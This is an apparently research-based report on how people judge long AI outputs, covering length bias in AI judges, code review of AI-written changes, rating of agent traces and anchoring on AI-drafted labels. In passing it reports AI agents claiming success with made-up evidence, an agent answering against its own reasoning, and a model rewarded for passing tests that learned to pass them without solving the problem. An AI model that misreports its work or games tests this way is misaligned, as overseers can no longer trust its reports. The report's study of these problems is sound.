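Adjusting for length made AlpacaEval harder to exploit by writing longer answers. It also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98, according to *RainbowPO*. The adjusted AI judge therefore ranks models much as the arena's visitors do, but visitors may have biases of their own, so the agreement doesn't show that either ranking is right. *Style Outweighs Substance* found no correlation between AI judges' preferences and more concrete measures of model quality.

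### When the adjustment removes real quality

The main objection is that the extra words are often useful. Hu and colleagues tested this by prompting GPT-4 to answer in three ways and comparing those answers with its ordinary ones. The table shows how often each kind of answer won according to people, the AI judge and the length-controlled score.

| Kind of answer | People | AI judge, unadjusted | AI judge, length-controlled |
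|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

In all three cases, the unadjusted judge was closer to people's judgments than the length-controlled score was. People clearly preferred the detailed, relevant and logical answers, but the adjustment scored them the same as ordinary ones. The adjustment removed a real improvement if people's preferences reflect quality, but it was partly justified if length swayed people too, and the experiment doesn't show which is true.

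A regression has particular trouble separating length from content here because the prompt changed both together. If nearly every new answer is longer than the one it is compared with, there are few pairs of equal length, so the adjusted score is partly a guess about comparisons that raters never made. The worked example has the same weakness. Its 55% is an estimate for reports of equal length, even though every report in the data was at least 100 words longer than the baseline's.

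Hu and colleagues propose comparing each answer with a baseline answer from the same length band, such as 200 to 400 words. People and the AI judge then agreed to within about one percentage point on average. In people's judgments, concise answers won 29.6% of the time, up from 10.8% against ordinary answers. Matching lengths avoids the guesswork, but like the length budget for book summaries, it only shows whether an answer is good for its length.

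Arena acknowledges that its correction for sentiment relies on observational data, so a positive tone may just accompany better answers. The same may be true of length. To estimate the effect of length itself, developers could add empty words to randomly chosen reports, measure how much this raises their win rate, and subtract only that amount.

The peer-review trial gives a rough idea of the difference this could make. Adding 487 words raised the log odds of a higher score from 0 to ln(0.64 / 0.36) ≈ 0.58, or about 0.12 per hundred words. If padding had the same effect on reports, the model in the worked example would keep a win rate of about 60%, instead of 55%. The five-point difference would count as the value of what the extra words contained. Peer reviews are a very different task, so a developer would have to remeasure the effect on the reports themselves.

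Neither method can make up for raters skipping the rent table. An adjustment for length would reduce Report B's advantage by the same amount whether or not its rent is correct, because the adjustment depends only on the report being 500 words longer.

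## Reviewing long code changes

Software companies have had people check long, technical work for decades through code review. A programmer submits a set of edits, called a change or pull request, to a shared program. Before the edits take effect, a colleague reads them and accepts them, asks for revisions or rejects them.

Results for single changes probably understate the work of comparing two AI-written changes. A reviewer usually judges one change, while a rater comparing two has to read both and weigh their faults against each other. Both changes edit the same program, so the rater needs to learn how it works only once. But two models may fix the same problem in different files and with different designs, in which case most of the second change is new to the rater.

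### The advice to review 200 to 400 lines

Programmers often hear that they should review no more than 200 to 400 lines of code at a time. The advice comes from SmartBear, a company that sells code-review software. In 2006 it published a study of about 2,500 reviews on a Cisco programming team, involving 50 developers and 3.2 million lines of code. Reviewers recorded fewer defects per thousand lines when the change was larger.

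SmartBear had a commercial interest in the result, because teams that do frequent small reviews have more reason to buy software that organizes them. The researchers also knew only how many defects reviewers had found, not how many each change contained, so the lower rate in longer changes may have another explanation. Suppose reviewers record 6 defects in a 200-line change and 12 in a 1,000-line change. The rate falls from 30 per thousand lines to 12, perhaps because they skimmed the longer change. But long changes often include repetitive code where mistakes are less likely, and then the rate would fall even if reviewers found every defect. The range is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the study can't show how many more defects a reviewer misses in 800 lines than in 400.

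### A bug in the last file

Most review tools list the files in a change alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) used planted bugs to study the effect of file order.

The researchers first looked at 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects. People had left review comments on only about 12% of them. Files further down the list received fewer comments, even after the researchers accounted for the number of lines edited, the number of people commenting and whether the file contained tests. However, *Does Order Matter?* (2026) points out that review activity is not the same as effectiveness. The later files may have needed fewer comments.

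In the experiment, 106 people reviewed a change with five files. They did not know that the researchers had planted a bug in the first file and another in the last. One bug left out level 2 from a 10% discount meant for customers at membership levels 2 to 4. The other, a missing instruction, doubled the shipping cost for British customers. The researchers randomly assigned which bug was in the first file for each participant.

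| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rule | 34 of 56 people (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Shipping cost | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The odds of finding the discount bug were 34/22 when its file came first and 18/32 when it didn't, a drop of 64%. *Does Order Matter?* treats these odds as probabilities when it says bugs in the first file were 64% more likely to be found. The probability of finding the discount bug was 69% higher when its file came first. For the shipping bug it was 21% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.346).

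Of the 106 participants, 26 found both bugs and 30 found neither. Of the other 50, 34 found only the bug in the first file and 16 found only the bug in the last. If position made no difference, a split that uneven would occur less than 2% of the time.

The whole change was under 300 lines, within SmartBear's recommended range, so keeping changes short does not prevent the problem. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that reviewers' attention declines as they go down the list of files, or that they use up their working memory on the early ones. Reviewers may also skim the last file because they want to finish. The experiment can't separate these causes. About three quarters of participants said the position of each bug had not influenced whether they found it.

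The order of files could decide a comparison. Suppose Candidate A has a bug in its first file and Candidate B has an equally serious bug in its last, and a rater has a 61% chance of finding A's and, independently, a 36% chance of finding B's. The rater will find only A's bug 39% of the time, only B's 14% of the time, and both or neither the remaining 47%. If the cases where the rater finds both or neither split evenly, B wins about 62% of comparisons.

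Developers could shuffle the files separately for each rater so that the same bug isn't always last. The advantage of appearing early would then average out over many raters, but each rater would still miss as many bugs. Fregnan and colleagues propose putting the most problematic files first. This could help reviewers catch more of the important bugs, but someone would need to know where the problems are likely to be.

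The experiment also gives a rough idea of how slowly people read code. The first file was on participants' screens for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1 minutes, though the two files with bugs had only about 45 lines each. At the faster rate, reading two 500-line candidates would take over two hours. This may be too high because the times include writing comments and two files could be on the screen at once.

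### What reviewers say about AI-written changes

The participants in that experiment reviewed a single change that the researchers had written to be manageable. Many programmers now face a queue of changes written with AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) studied reviewers at Microsoft. The researchers interviewed 24 developers, most of whom had unusually heavy review loads. They then surveyed a random sample of people who had recently commented on code and received 2,590 usable responses.

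The survey asked how often developers had various problems, and whether these had become more or less common since AI began helping to write the code.

| Reported problem | Happens at least half the time | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| There was no evidence of adequate testing | 40% | 34% | 34% |
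| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The description lacked context I needed | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |

Descriptions of code changes had improved, perhaps because AI tools write one for changes that would previously have had none. But a description doesn't help much if its author can't answer questions about the code. This problem had become more common for 49% of respondents and less common for 26%. An interviewee said that reviewers used to read a trusted colleague's work less rigorously, but now had to check every change as if an intern had written it.

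Developers also reported fatigue. Of the respondents, 56% said code review left them more mentally drained than before, while 24% disagreed. Fifty-three percent said they had less patience and focus for it, while 19% disagreed.

These answers compare how people feel now with how they remember feeling before AI. The researchers did not plant bugs or count the ones reviewers missed, so the answers don't show that a reviewer misses more bugs at 5 p.m. than at 9 a.m. Only about 9% of the people invited gave usable responses, and developers who were unhappy with AI-written code may have been especially keen to reply. Still, the answers on thoroughness add information that reading times don't provide, because developers reported that their own reviews fell short of what they wanted.

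### Does AI review help people keep up?

Companies can also use AI to review the code. In a survey at Microsoft, 82% of respondents had personally used AI for this, and 93% had seen comments from an AI review bot. If AI review solved the volume problem, developers who used it more should have had less trouble keeping up.

Newman and colleagues looked for this pattern using four measures of how much developers used AI review or encountered its comments, and none showed it. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty. The researchers suspect that a heavy workload leads people to adopt AI review, which would produce this association even if the tools save time.

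Still, 78% of respondents said AI had made their reviews better and 4% said worse, while 68% said it had made them faster and 11% said slower. This is compatible with the other result, since the number of reviews can grow by more than the time per review falls. But people can misjudge their own speed and thoroughness, and 46% said that when they relied on AI, they worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient.

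AI comments can also direct attention to the wrong things. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which reviewers with AI help reported a greater number of minor problems but not of serious ones. For a rater comparing two long changes, a list of small faults in one candidate could be worse than no help if it distracts from a serious fault in the other.

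### What company records show

Software companies keep detailed records that can be used to measure how much longer reviews take, which survey answers cannot do. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from Jellyfish, a company that helps employers track their engineering teams. The paper compares firms before and after they adopted AI coding tools, using firms that adopted later or not at all to estimate what would have happened otherwise. This works if the timing of adoption was unrelated to how the firms were already changing.

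*Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes in detail a paper that has two versions, one from August 2026 and one from November. The November version covers five more months. The table shows the estimated effects of AI agents, which write code with little supervision.

| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
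| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Completed work items | No significant change | +13.7% (borderline significant) |

A work item counts as completed once its code is in use. Chen and Stratton set out to explain the gap between code written and work completed, and they attribute it to a bottleneck in code review. According to Woodruff, the November version finds that changes took 56.1% longer to get from submission to approval. The wait for a reviewer to start was 59.9% longer, active review took 58.5% longer, and reviewers left 38.6% more comments per change.

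"Active review" probably includes time when nobody was reading. If it measured only hands-on work, total review time would have more than doubled, because there were 35.7% more changes and each took 58.5% longer. But the economists estimate that review labor rose by 43.4%, almost exactly as much as the number of lines of code. By this rough arithmetic, reviewers put in about as much work per line as before. The rest of the added time may have been spent waiting for authors to revise their code.

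The records also don't fit easily with what Microsoft's developers said about size. Lines of code and the number of pull requests grew by similar percentages, so the average change became only about 6% longer. Both findings can be true if most changes stayed small and a few became very large, or if Microsoft differs from the other firms.

### Evidence against a simple bottleneck

The November estimate of 13.7% suggests that review is not an absolute limit and that some of the extra code becomes finished work. The estimate is higher than the 12% that Chen and Stratton had treated as the upper limit in August. The effect may be growing as firms move staff from writing code to reviewing it, or the estimates may be imprecise.

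Woodruff first argued that most teams faced with large amounts of AI-written code approve it without proper review, and that the code they release breaks more often. He withdrew both claims a few days later after reading the paper, which showed that reviews had become slower and had more comments, with no significant change in bug reports per developer. He now thinks reviews are slower partly because reviewers are catching bad code and sending it back.

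The firms in the study may be more disciplined than most, as Woodruff notes, because they pay for software that tracks their engineers. Bug reports are also an incomplete measure of defects, since a bug may go unnoticed for months. Some organizations do seem to have cut back on human review. Newman and colleagues cite a mid-sized company that told its staff to double their output with AI, after which AI review largely replaced human review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that many AI-written pull requests receive no review. It also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. AI-written changes therefore seem to get more scrutiny than usual in some places and none in others.

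Review is also not the only thing that could hold back finished work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, find that human bottlenecks weaken the gains from AI throughout software production. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In a standard model where the two start out equally important, output is

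Y = (0.5A⁻³ + 0.5H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is AI effort and H is human effort, both equal to 1 at the start. The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. Doubling A raises output by only 21%, and even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26% unless people also did more.

But Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four large app stores without any increase in total use. A review bottleneck can't explain this, because the new apps had already been released. Some of the extra software may not have been very useful to anyone.

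In the Jellyfish data, 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code, which may be the most relevant figure there for raters. A rater hired to compare two changes will often be seeing the program for the first time, and has to learn how it works before judging either change. Adding raters would get through more comparisons, but each would also have to learn the program first.

### When a suggested fix becomes more reading

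Meta tested what happens when reviewers get more AI-written material to look at. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani et al., 2025) describes a tool in which an AI model writes a patch when a reviewer asks for a correction. The engineer who wrote the change can accept the patch with a click.

The AI patch tool was supposed to save code authors time. To check that it didn't slow reviewers down, the researchers ran a five-week randomized trial in late 2024, comparing reviews with patches from GPT-4o to reviews with no AI patches. Changes spent 5.5% longer in review when reviewers could see the patches. Reviewers also spent 5.5% or 6.7% more time looking at each change (the paper gives both figures). Engineers said they felt they had to check the AI's patch before approving the change, although the patch was meant for the code's author.

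In a second trial, the researchers collapsed the patches by default on reviewers' screens, though reviewers could still open them. Time in review was 0.4% longer than without AI and viewing time was 1.2% longer, but neither difference was statistically significant. The large slowdown had disappeared, though a small one could remain. Code authors accepted patches for about the same share of suitable comments in both trials (10.7% and 10.5%).

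The remedy moved the job of checking patches from reviewers to authors. This is sensible if authors check them well, but neither trial measured whether more faulty patches got through after reviewers stopped checking. Reviewers might also trust patches from a newer model and check them less, and longer patches might be even more work to review.

When developers add a summary or AI-written critique next to each candidate to help raters, conscientious raters may feel obliged to check it against the code, while others may read it instead of the code. Collapsing it by default would let raters decide when they need it.

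### What tests can settle

Code has an advantage over a warehouse report because a computer can run it. Maddila and colleagues describe three kinds of automated check at Meta. Build checks confirm that the program can be assembled from its source code. Linters scan the code for suspicious patterns and style violations without running it. Tests run the code and check that it does what it should. A unit test covers one small piece, an integration test covers several pieces working together, and an end-to-end test imitates someone using the whole program.

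Tests can be much more reliable than a tired reader. In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, just over half of the participants missed the discount bug. A test checking that a level-2 customer gets a 10% discount would catch it every time, wherever its file appears in the change. It would also catch the bug if another programmer reintroduced it later.

But a test checks only the cases someone thought to include. Tests for levels 1, 3 and 5 would all pass and miss the bug. AI tools can write more tests, but a tool that bases its tests on what the faulty code does may write one that expects level-2 customers to receive no discount. That test would pass because of the bug and fail once someone fixed it. Some of the developers Newman and colleagues interviewed had seen AI-written tests that checked nothing useful or fitted the existing code too closely.

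Bugs can also appear far from the code that changed. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved its intended problem but would have broken the way almost everyone viewed their email. The team noticed only after accepting the change. An end-to-end test of the email screen might have caught this, but only if somebody had known that the screen was connected to the code being fixed.

Relying on tests is riskier when a model has been rewarded in training for passing them, because it can learn to pass them without solving the problem. The programming model did this in the disputed experiment by Wen and colleagues. Developers should therefore keep some tests hidden from the model they are training.

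With good hidden tests, many comparisons don't need a rater to read the code. If one candidate passes and the other fails because of a real bug, the first is better for most purposes. Raters can then spend their time on pairs where both candidates pass. These pairs will be harder to judge because the tests have already filtered out those with obvious differences, so raters may agree less often even if they are just as careful as before.

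### What still needs reading

When both candidates pass, a rater doesn't necessarily have to read every line with equal care. Kamalı and colleagues list several things that people continued to judge after automated checks became common, including design, naming, clarity, fit with the requirements and effects on other parts of the system. AI reviewers can now comment on all of these, but someone still has to decide whether the comments are right. For a long change, it makes sense to read these parts first:

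- **The request and the explanation.** A change can pass every test and solve the wrong problem. At Microsoft, 56% of respondents said they now spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem, and 15% disagreed.
- **The tests themselves.** A rater should compare the expected results with the written requirements, not with the code, and look for tests that the candidate has weakened or deleted.
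- **Code that no test runs.** Software can list these lines automatically. Rare errors and unusual inputs often end up here, because they are awkward to test.
- **Connections to the rest of the program.** A short edit to a function that hundreds of other files use may deserve more time than a long new file that nothing else depends on yet.
- **The overall design.** Two candidates may behave identically today while one copies code that already exists elsewhere, so that future programmers have to fix every bug twice.

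Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about how they decide whether an AI-written change is worth reviewing. Respondents wanted similar things: a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, evidence beyond passing automated tests, and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility for the code afterward. The survey recorded stated preferences and didn't test whether changes that meet them contain fewer bugs.

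A rater comparing two candidates usually has nobody to ask. When a reviewer at a company doesn't understand why a function exists, the author can explain or remove it. The rater has to guess or read more of the program, and may choose the candidate that is easier to follow. That is a fair reason if someone will have to maintain the code, but the rater may also miss a bug in the simpler candidate that the harder one avoids.

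## Reading the records of AI agents at work

An agent trace is the step-by-step record of what an AI agent read, decided and did. Raters need it to see how the agent produced a code change, because the finished change shows only the result. Developers have people read traces to find out why an agent failed, or whether a good result came from sound work.

Suppose the retailer asks an agent to choose the cheapest warehouse site, with rent and delivery costing no more than $700,000 a year. The trace has 12 steps:

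1. The agent reads the request and the budget.
2. It finds lease offers for three sites, X, Y and Z.
3. It opens the offer for X and notes a yearly rent of $480,000.
4. It opens the offer for Y, which asks for $150,000 a quarter, and notes a yearly rent of $150,000.
5. It opens the offer for Z and notes a yearly rent of $520,000.
6. It looks up yearly delivery costs: $190,000 from X, $160,000 from Y and $170,000 from Z.
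7. It enters the figures in a spreadsheet and adds up X's costs incorrectly.
8. It checks the sums and corrects X's total to $670,000.
9. It ranks Y first, at $310,000.
10. It confirms that Y is within the budget.
11. It writes a recommendation for Y.
12. It sends the recommendation and reports that the task is complete.

Y actually costs $760,000 a year, so the agent has failed. A rater who knows the right answer is X can see this from step 11 alone. Many test tasks for agents come with an answer or an automatic check, so the result is quick to judge.

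Finding the cause takes longer. The wrong total in step 9 comes from the spreadsheet in step 7, which comes from the note in step 4. At each step, the rater has to work out whether the agent made the mistake there or carried it over. The agent corrected the mistake in step 7, so that mistake isn't the cause, though a rater might blame it. A rater might also blame steps 8 and 10, which were checks that should have caught the wrong rent. Step 4 looks fine unless the rater reads the lease.

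### How errors stay hidden in real traces

In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had people study failed traces that averaged 156 steps. Raters looked for the earliest step that introduced an error that was relevant to the failure and never repaired. That is step 4 in the warehouse trace. In the real traces, a median of 48 steps came after the error.

One of these traces closely resembles the warehouse example. A team of agents had to plan a three-day trip on a budget of $1,200. At steps 73 and 74 of 223, the agent responsible for lodging recorded nightly prices as two-night totals, including $317 for the place the team later chose. Another agent approved the budget, and a third fixed a $100 mistake in the food and activities budget, but no agent corrected the lodging price. Flights at $596 and two nights of lodging at $634 already came to $1,230. The search results didn't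 state whether prices were per night, so a rater had to know the test's pricing rule to catch the error. The automatic check failed the plan for other reasons and never tested the budget, so its verdict didn't reveal the error either.

Long traces also contain many mistakes that turn out not to matter. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three people marked 381 errors in 50 failed traces, or 7.6 per trace. Each trace had only one critical error, defined as the earliest one responsible for the failure, and the agents later repaired 62% of the others.

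*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,184 failed attempts at command-line tasks. The median decisive error came at step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble at about step 16. In one case, a command to enter a project folder failed at step 2 without an error message. The agent built an entire website in the wrong folder and saw the first error message at step 23.

Raters can't rely on an agent's own report of success. Zhao and colleagues found that agents claimed success with made-up evidence in 26% of failed attempts. Raters can therefore check the result quickly only if they can inspect the work itself or run a test on it.

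A correct result can also hide poor work. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that gave the right name in answer to a trivia question but wasted eight search cycles on other actors along the way. One agent, asked to confirm that the person was an actor, concluded "software engineer" in its reasoning but answered "yes". A rater who looked only at the final answer would have approved this work.

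### How long people take

In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had four people with experience in software engineering and debugging mark every error in 148 traces. A first pass through a trace took about 30 minutes when the agent was researching a question and 40 minutes when it was fixing a software bug. Machine-learning researchers then checked the labels in four rounds of about 20 minutes each, bringing the total per trace to about 110 minutes for research and 120 minutes for bug fixing.

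Even 40 minutes is far too short to read everything. The bug-fixing traces averaged about 617,000 tokens, or roughly 460,000 words, which would take 32 hours to read at 240 words a minute. Much of this is probably formatting and repeated context, since the record of each step can include the conversation so far. Raters therefore have to skip some of the text, and a good rater has to know which parts. The raters also didn't check web pages or other information outside the trace, which would have taken more time. They earned $12.66 per trace, which may have encouraged them to hurry, though the later checks offer some protection against rushed judgments.

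*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports shorter times, about 20 minutes for a customer-service trace and 30 for one in which an agent wrote code to analyze data. But its three raters, all experienced data scientists, had an easier job. AI judges had already flagged possible errors, and the raters only had to decide whether each flag was in the right place and gave a good reason. They didn't have to look for errors the judges had missed.

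In LongRCA Bench, raters typically took 30 to 40 minutes to name the agent responsible for a failure and the step where the failure began, with AI summaries to help them navigate the record. The main round produced 1,343 sets of labels, or about 670 to 900 hours of work at that pace.

These times don't show that a trace of 156 steps is as easy to read as one of 30, because the LongRCA raters had to find one error, while the TRAIL raters had to find them all, and the studies count steps differently.

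### Raters agree on the result more than on the cause

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces OS-RecoveryEval, which tests whether agents that operate a computer can recover from their own mistakes. Graduate students in AI judged whether agents had completed their tasks, using a list of requirements for each task. For three of the agents, a second person independently judged 30% of the traces. The two judges agreed 89.2% to 98.6% of the time, depending on the agent.

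These agents usually failed, which raises chance agreement, but kappa was still high, at 0.77 to 0.88. The raters had read the full history, so the study doesn't show how well or how quickly people can judge from the result alone.

People agreed much less about causes. In LongRCA Bench, several agents usually worked together, each with a role such as planning or checking. Zhang and colleagues compared 310 pairs of labels, each pair from two people who had independently studied the same trace. The two people named the same role 66.1% of the time and the same step 40.3%. The table shows how far apart their chosen steps were.

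| Distance between the two steps | All pairs | Same role named | Different roles named |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 59.0% | 3.8% |
| 1–5 steps | 10.0% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 6–20 steps | 11.6% | 8.3% | 18.1% |
| More than 20 steps | 38.1% | 24.4% | 64.8% |

When raters disagreed, they usually chose steps that were far apart. The median distance between their steps was zero when they named the same role and 42 when they named different roles. Raters who disagreed seem to have had different explanations of the failure. In the warehouse trace, one rater might blame the agent that misread the lease, and another the agent that checked the budget.

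Agreement on the exact step is also a demanding standard. Two people choosing at random among 145 steps, the median length, would match less than 1% of the time, so 40.3% reflects a lot of shared judgment. Some small differences hardly matter. In the travel case, the official answer was step 73, where the agent first misread a price, but step 74 is where it noted the price of the place it eventually chose.

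Practice may help. In an earlier training round on 100 traces, the same raters agreed on the exact step only 24.7% of the time. The definition of the cause stayed the same between rounds, but the raters got better at searching long histories and recording evidence. The second round used different traces, though, so some of the improvement may have come from easier cases.

The two studies differed in their agents, tasks and raters as well as in the question raters answered. But in LongRCA Bench, the same people read the same traces to identify both the role and the step, so those differences don't explain the gap between the two. Identifying the role was easier partly because there were at most seven roles to choose from.

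### AI summaries as a map

Zhang and colleagues gave raters AI-written summaries of what happened in each part of a trace. As precautions, they told the model to describe the activity without judging the cause of the failure and required raters to support every label with evidence from the original trace.

A neutral summary can still mislead. If a summary of steps 3 to 5 reads "The agent recorded the yearly rent for each site", it repeats the agent's mistake as fact. A rater looking for errors would probably skip those steps and open step 7, where the summary mentions a wrong sum. Book summaries had the same weakness when raters could check them only against other summaries.

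The researchers' automated method gives a rough idea of how often this might happen. A model summarized each part of a trace and suggested steps that might explain the failure. The method then retrieved the original text of up to 80 of these steps, along with earlier instructions that one agent had given another. In a test on 200 traces, the retrieved text left out the point where the failure began 37% of the time. Human raters may miss fewer because they can go back and search elsewhere. The study did not compare raters with and without summaries, so it is unclear whether the summaries saved time or changed anyone's answer.

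### Checking an AI's draft

Researchers can save more work by having a model draft the labels. Zhao and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to propose labels and supporting evidence for each trace. Two people then reviewed every failed trace in full, checked the evidence and settled the labels. Their kappas ranged from 0.78 to 0.94.

Agreement here is much higher than in LongRCA Bench, but both reviewers started from the same draft. People often give too much weight to the first answer they see, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. If both reviewers lean toward the draft, they will agree more often even when it is wrong.

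A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose each reviewer independently accepts the draft with probability a, whether or not it is right, and otherwise works out an answer alone. Suppose also that any two independent answers, including the draft, match with probability g. The reviewers then agree with probability

a² + (1 − a²)g.

With g = 0.4, about the rate in LongRCA Bench, and a = 0.8, the reviewers agree 78% of the time, nearly twice as often as before. But if the draft is right as often as a reviewer working alone, the labels are no more accurate.

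High agreement could also mean that the draft helped. A model's draft may cite a line in the lease that both reviewers would have missed, and they may agree because they have now seen it. Agreement after a shared draft is weaker evidence because it rises in both cases.

Qi and colleagues looked for anchoring in failed traces where raters saw drafts from three models. They compared each draft with the final label, which at least two of three raters had to agree on.

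| Model that wrote the draft | Customer-service traces | Coding traces |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.5% matched | 48.8% matched |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.8% matched | 31.4% matched |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.2% matched | 55.8% matched |

They point out that no single model consistently determined the final labels. This is reassuring, but raters could still have anchored on the drafts. In each column, the three rates add up to more than 100%, so every final label could have come from one of the three drafts. Raters may have chosen among the models' answers without considering a fourth. But a label that matches a draft doesn't prove anchoring, since a careful rater should often agree with a good draft.

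Rater agreement on the critical step was 91.2% in customer-service traces, which averaged 29 steps, and 66.7% in coding traces, which averaged 120. Raters had drafts for both kinds of trace, so the drafts cannot explain this gap. The coding figure excludes 24 of the original 110 traces because no two raters chose the same step in them. Including them would lower agreement to about 52%.

Some other reported measures of agreement also depend on earlier labels. Deshpande and colleagues describe agreement as high because reviewers changed the labels on only 5.31% of steps in research traces and 5.63% in coding traces. But the reviewers were correcting existing labels rather than making their own. Most steps had no error. Only about 19% of steps in the coding traces had one, so changes to 5.63% of steps are substantial by comparison.

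Pisupati and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, of 0.78 on 15 traces that all three raters labeled. The raters therefore usually agreed on whether an AI judge's flag was right. If the judges had missed the wrong rent in step 4, the raters could have agreed on every flag without anyone noticing the error.

### Keeping the draft from deciding the answer

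The safest method is to have raters record their own answer before they see the draft. This loses most of the time the draft saves, so developers might do it for a random sample and use the results to judge the rest. They could also put deliberate mistakes in some drafts and count how many raters accept them, since a rater who accepts an obvious mistake probably hasn't checked the draft against the record.

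Huang and colleagues built Annotrace, a tool in which a model answers the same questions as the rater. The tool records whether each final answer came from the person or the model, and the model can't overwrite a person's decision. Developers could use these records to find raters who accept nearly every suggestion, though some of those raters may just have received good suggestions.

The tool can also have a model read a sample of traces and propose the questions. Raters can edit these questions but may still anchor on them. If the model proposes "Was this step correct?", a rater may never consider whether the step was necessary. Huang and colleagues report that two models agreed on 91% of 22 answers about six traces, but this test was small and did not measure how people respond to the suggestions.

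### Choosing between two whole traces

In all seven of these studies, people labeled one trace at a time. None measured how long people take to choose the better of two traces, or how often they agree on the choice. Doubling the time for a single trace in LongRCA Bench would give 60 to 80 minutes per pair, but this could be badly wrong. A comparison could take less time because a rater needs to read the task only once and may not need to find the exact cause of a failure to see which agent did better. It could also take more, because weighing two long histories against each other is extra work.

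When only one agent completed the task, a reliable test can often show which agent did better, as it can with code changes. The comparison is probably harder when both agents succeeded or both failed, because raters then have to compare how the agents worked.

Suppose two raters compare two traces, and they agree on each trace independently at the rates measured for single traces. They would agree on whether each agent completed its task between 80% (0.892²) and 97% (0.986²) of the time. If both agents failed, the raters would agree on where each failure began only about 16% (0.403²) of the time. They could still prefer the same trace for different reasons, so the 16% figure does not predict how often their choices would match. But a developer who asked why one trace was better would often get two different explanations.

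The share of easy pairs depends on how good the agents are. If two attempts each succeed with probability p, independently, exactly one succeeds with probability

2p(1 − p).

If two agents each complete a task with probability p, independently of each other, exactly one succeeds in 50% of pairs when p = 0.5 but only 18% when p is 0.1 or 0.9. Developers who compare very weak or very strong agents will therefore have few pairs in which the outcome alone shows which agent did better. The real share may be lower, because two agents tend to succeed on the same easy tasks and fail on the same hard ones.

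When both agents fail, the choice between them also depends on what the developer wants to reward. One agent might misread the rent at step 4 but do everything else well, while the other reads every lease correctly but runs out of time before choosing a site. Raters could reasonably prefer either one, unless the developer states in the instructions whether a complete recommendation or correct figures matter more.

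If a rater prefers one 145-step trace to another, the choice doesn't show which of the 290 steps led to the preference. A label on a single step, such as step 4, would be much more specific, but it would be useful only if the rater had found the right step.

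## Editing or writing an answer instead of comparing two

A rater who chooses Report A over Report B leaves no record of the reason. If the rater instead opens Report B, multiplies the rent by four and rewrites the recommendation, developers can see which parts were wrong and what should replace them. Translators, doctors and programmers already correct machine output as part of their jobs, so a lot of this data exists before any developer pays for it.

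Some edits also take much more work than others. Once someone has found the wrong rent, changing the figure takes seconds. But B recommends its site because of that figure, so a complete correction means working out which site to recommend instead. If the editor fixes only the table, the report will contradict itself.

### Three kinds of training data from one edit

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways developers can use an edit. They can train the model to write the edited version, which makes it a demonstration, or to prefer the edited version to the original, which makes the two a comparison. They can also count the insertions, deletions and substitutions between the two versions and train the model to produce drafts that need fewer of them.

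Demonstrations and comparisons treat the unchanged text very differently. A language model writes one word at a time, so the probability of a report is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Imitating the edited version of B raises the probability of all 3,300 words, including any mistakes the editor missed. Training on the comparison raises the difference

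log P(edited) − log P(original).

The two versions are identical up to the first change, so everything before it cancels out. If the first change is to the rent, about 2,200 words in, the first two thirds of the report have no effect on the difference. The words after the change still have some effect because they now follow a different rent.

Misra and colleagues note that users may improve a draft and still leave it far from the best possible answer. The edited draft is then a poor text to imitate, but it can still be useful because it is better than the original.

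To analyze this, they assume that users edit according to a simple rule. If an ideal model would be three times as likely to write version 2 as version 1, users are three times as likely to change 1 into 2 as to change 2 into 1. If the two versions are equally common as drafts, 75% of the edits between them produce the better one. Under this rule, edits follow the Bradley–Terry model, as raters' choices are assumed to.

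In tests on two writing tasks, combining several kinds of data worked better than using one. One method trained several models and then, during use, shifted toward whichever model's drafts needed the least editing. However, the users were simulated and followed a simple rule that real people may not follow.

Counting changes is probably the weakest of the three signals for long reports, because the count measures the amount of typing and is a poor guide to how serious a fault was. Correcting the rent changes a few characters, while rewording the headings changes dozens.

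### How much time editing saves translators

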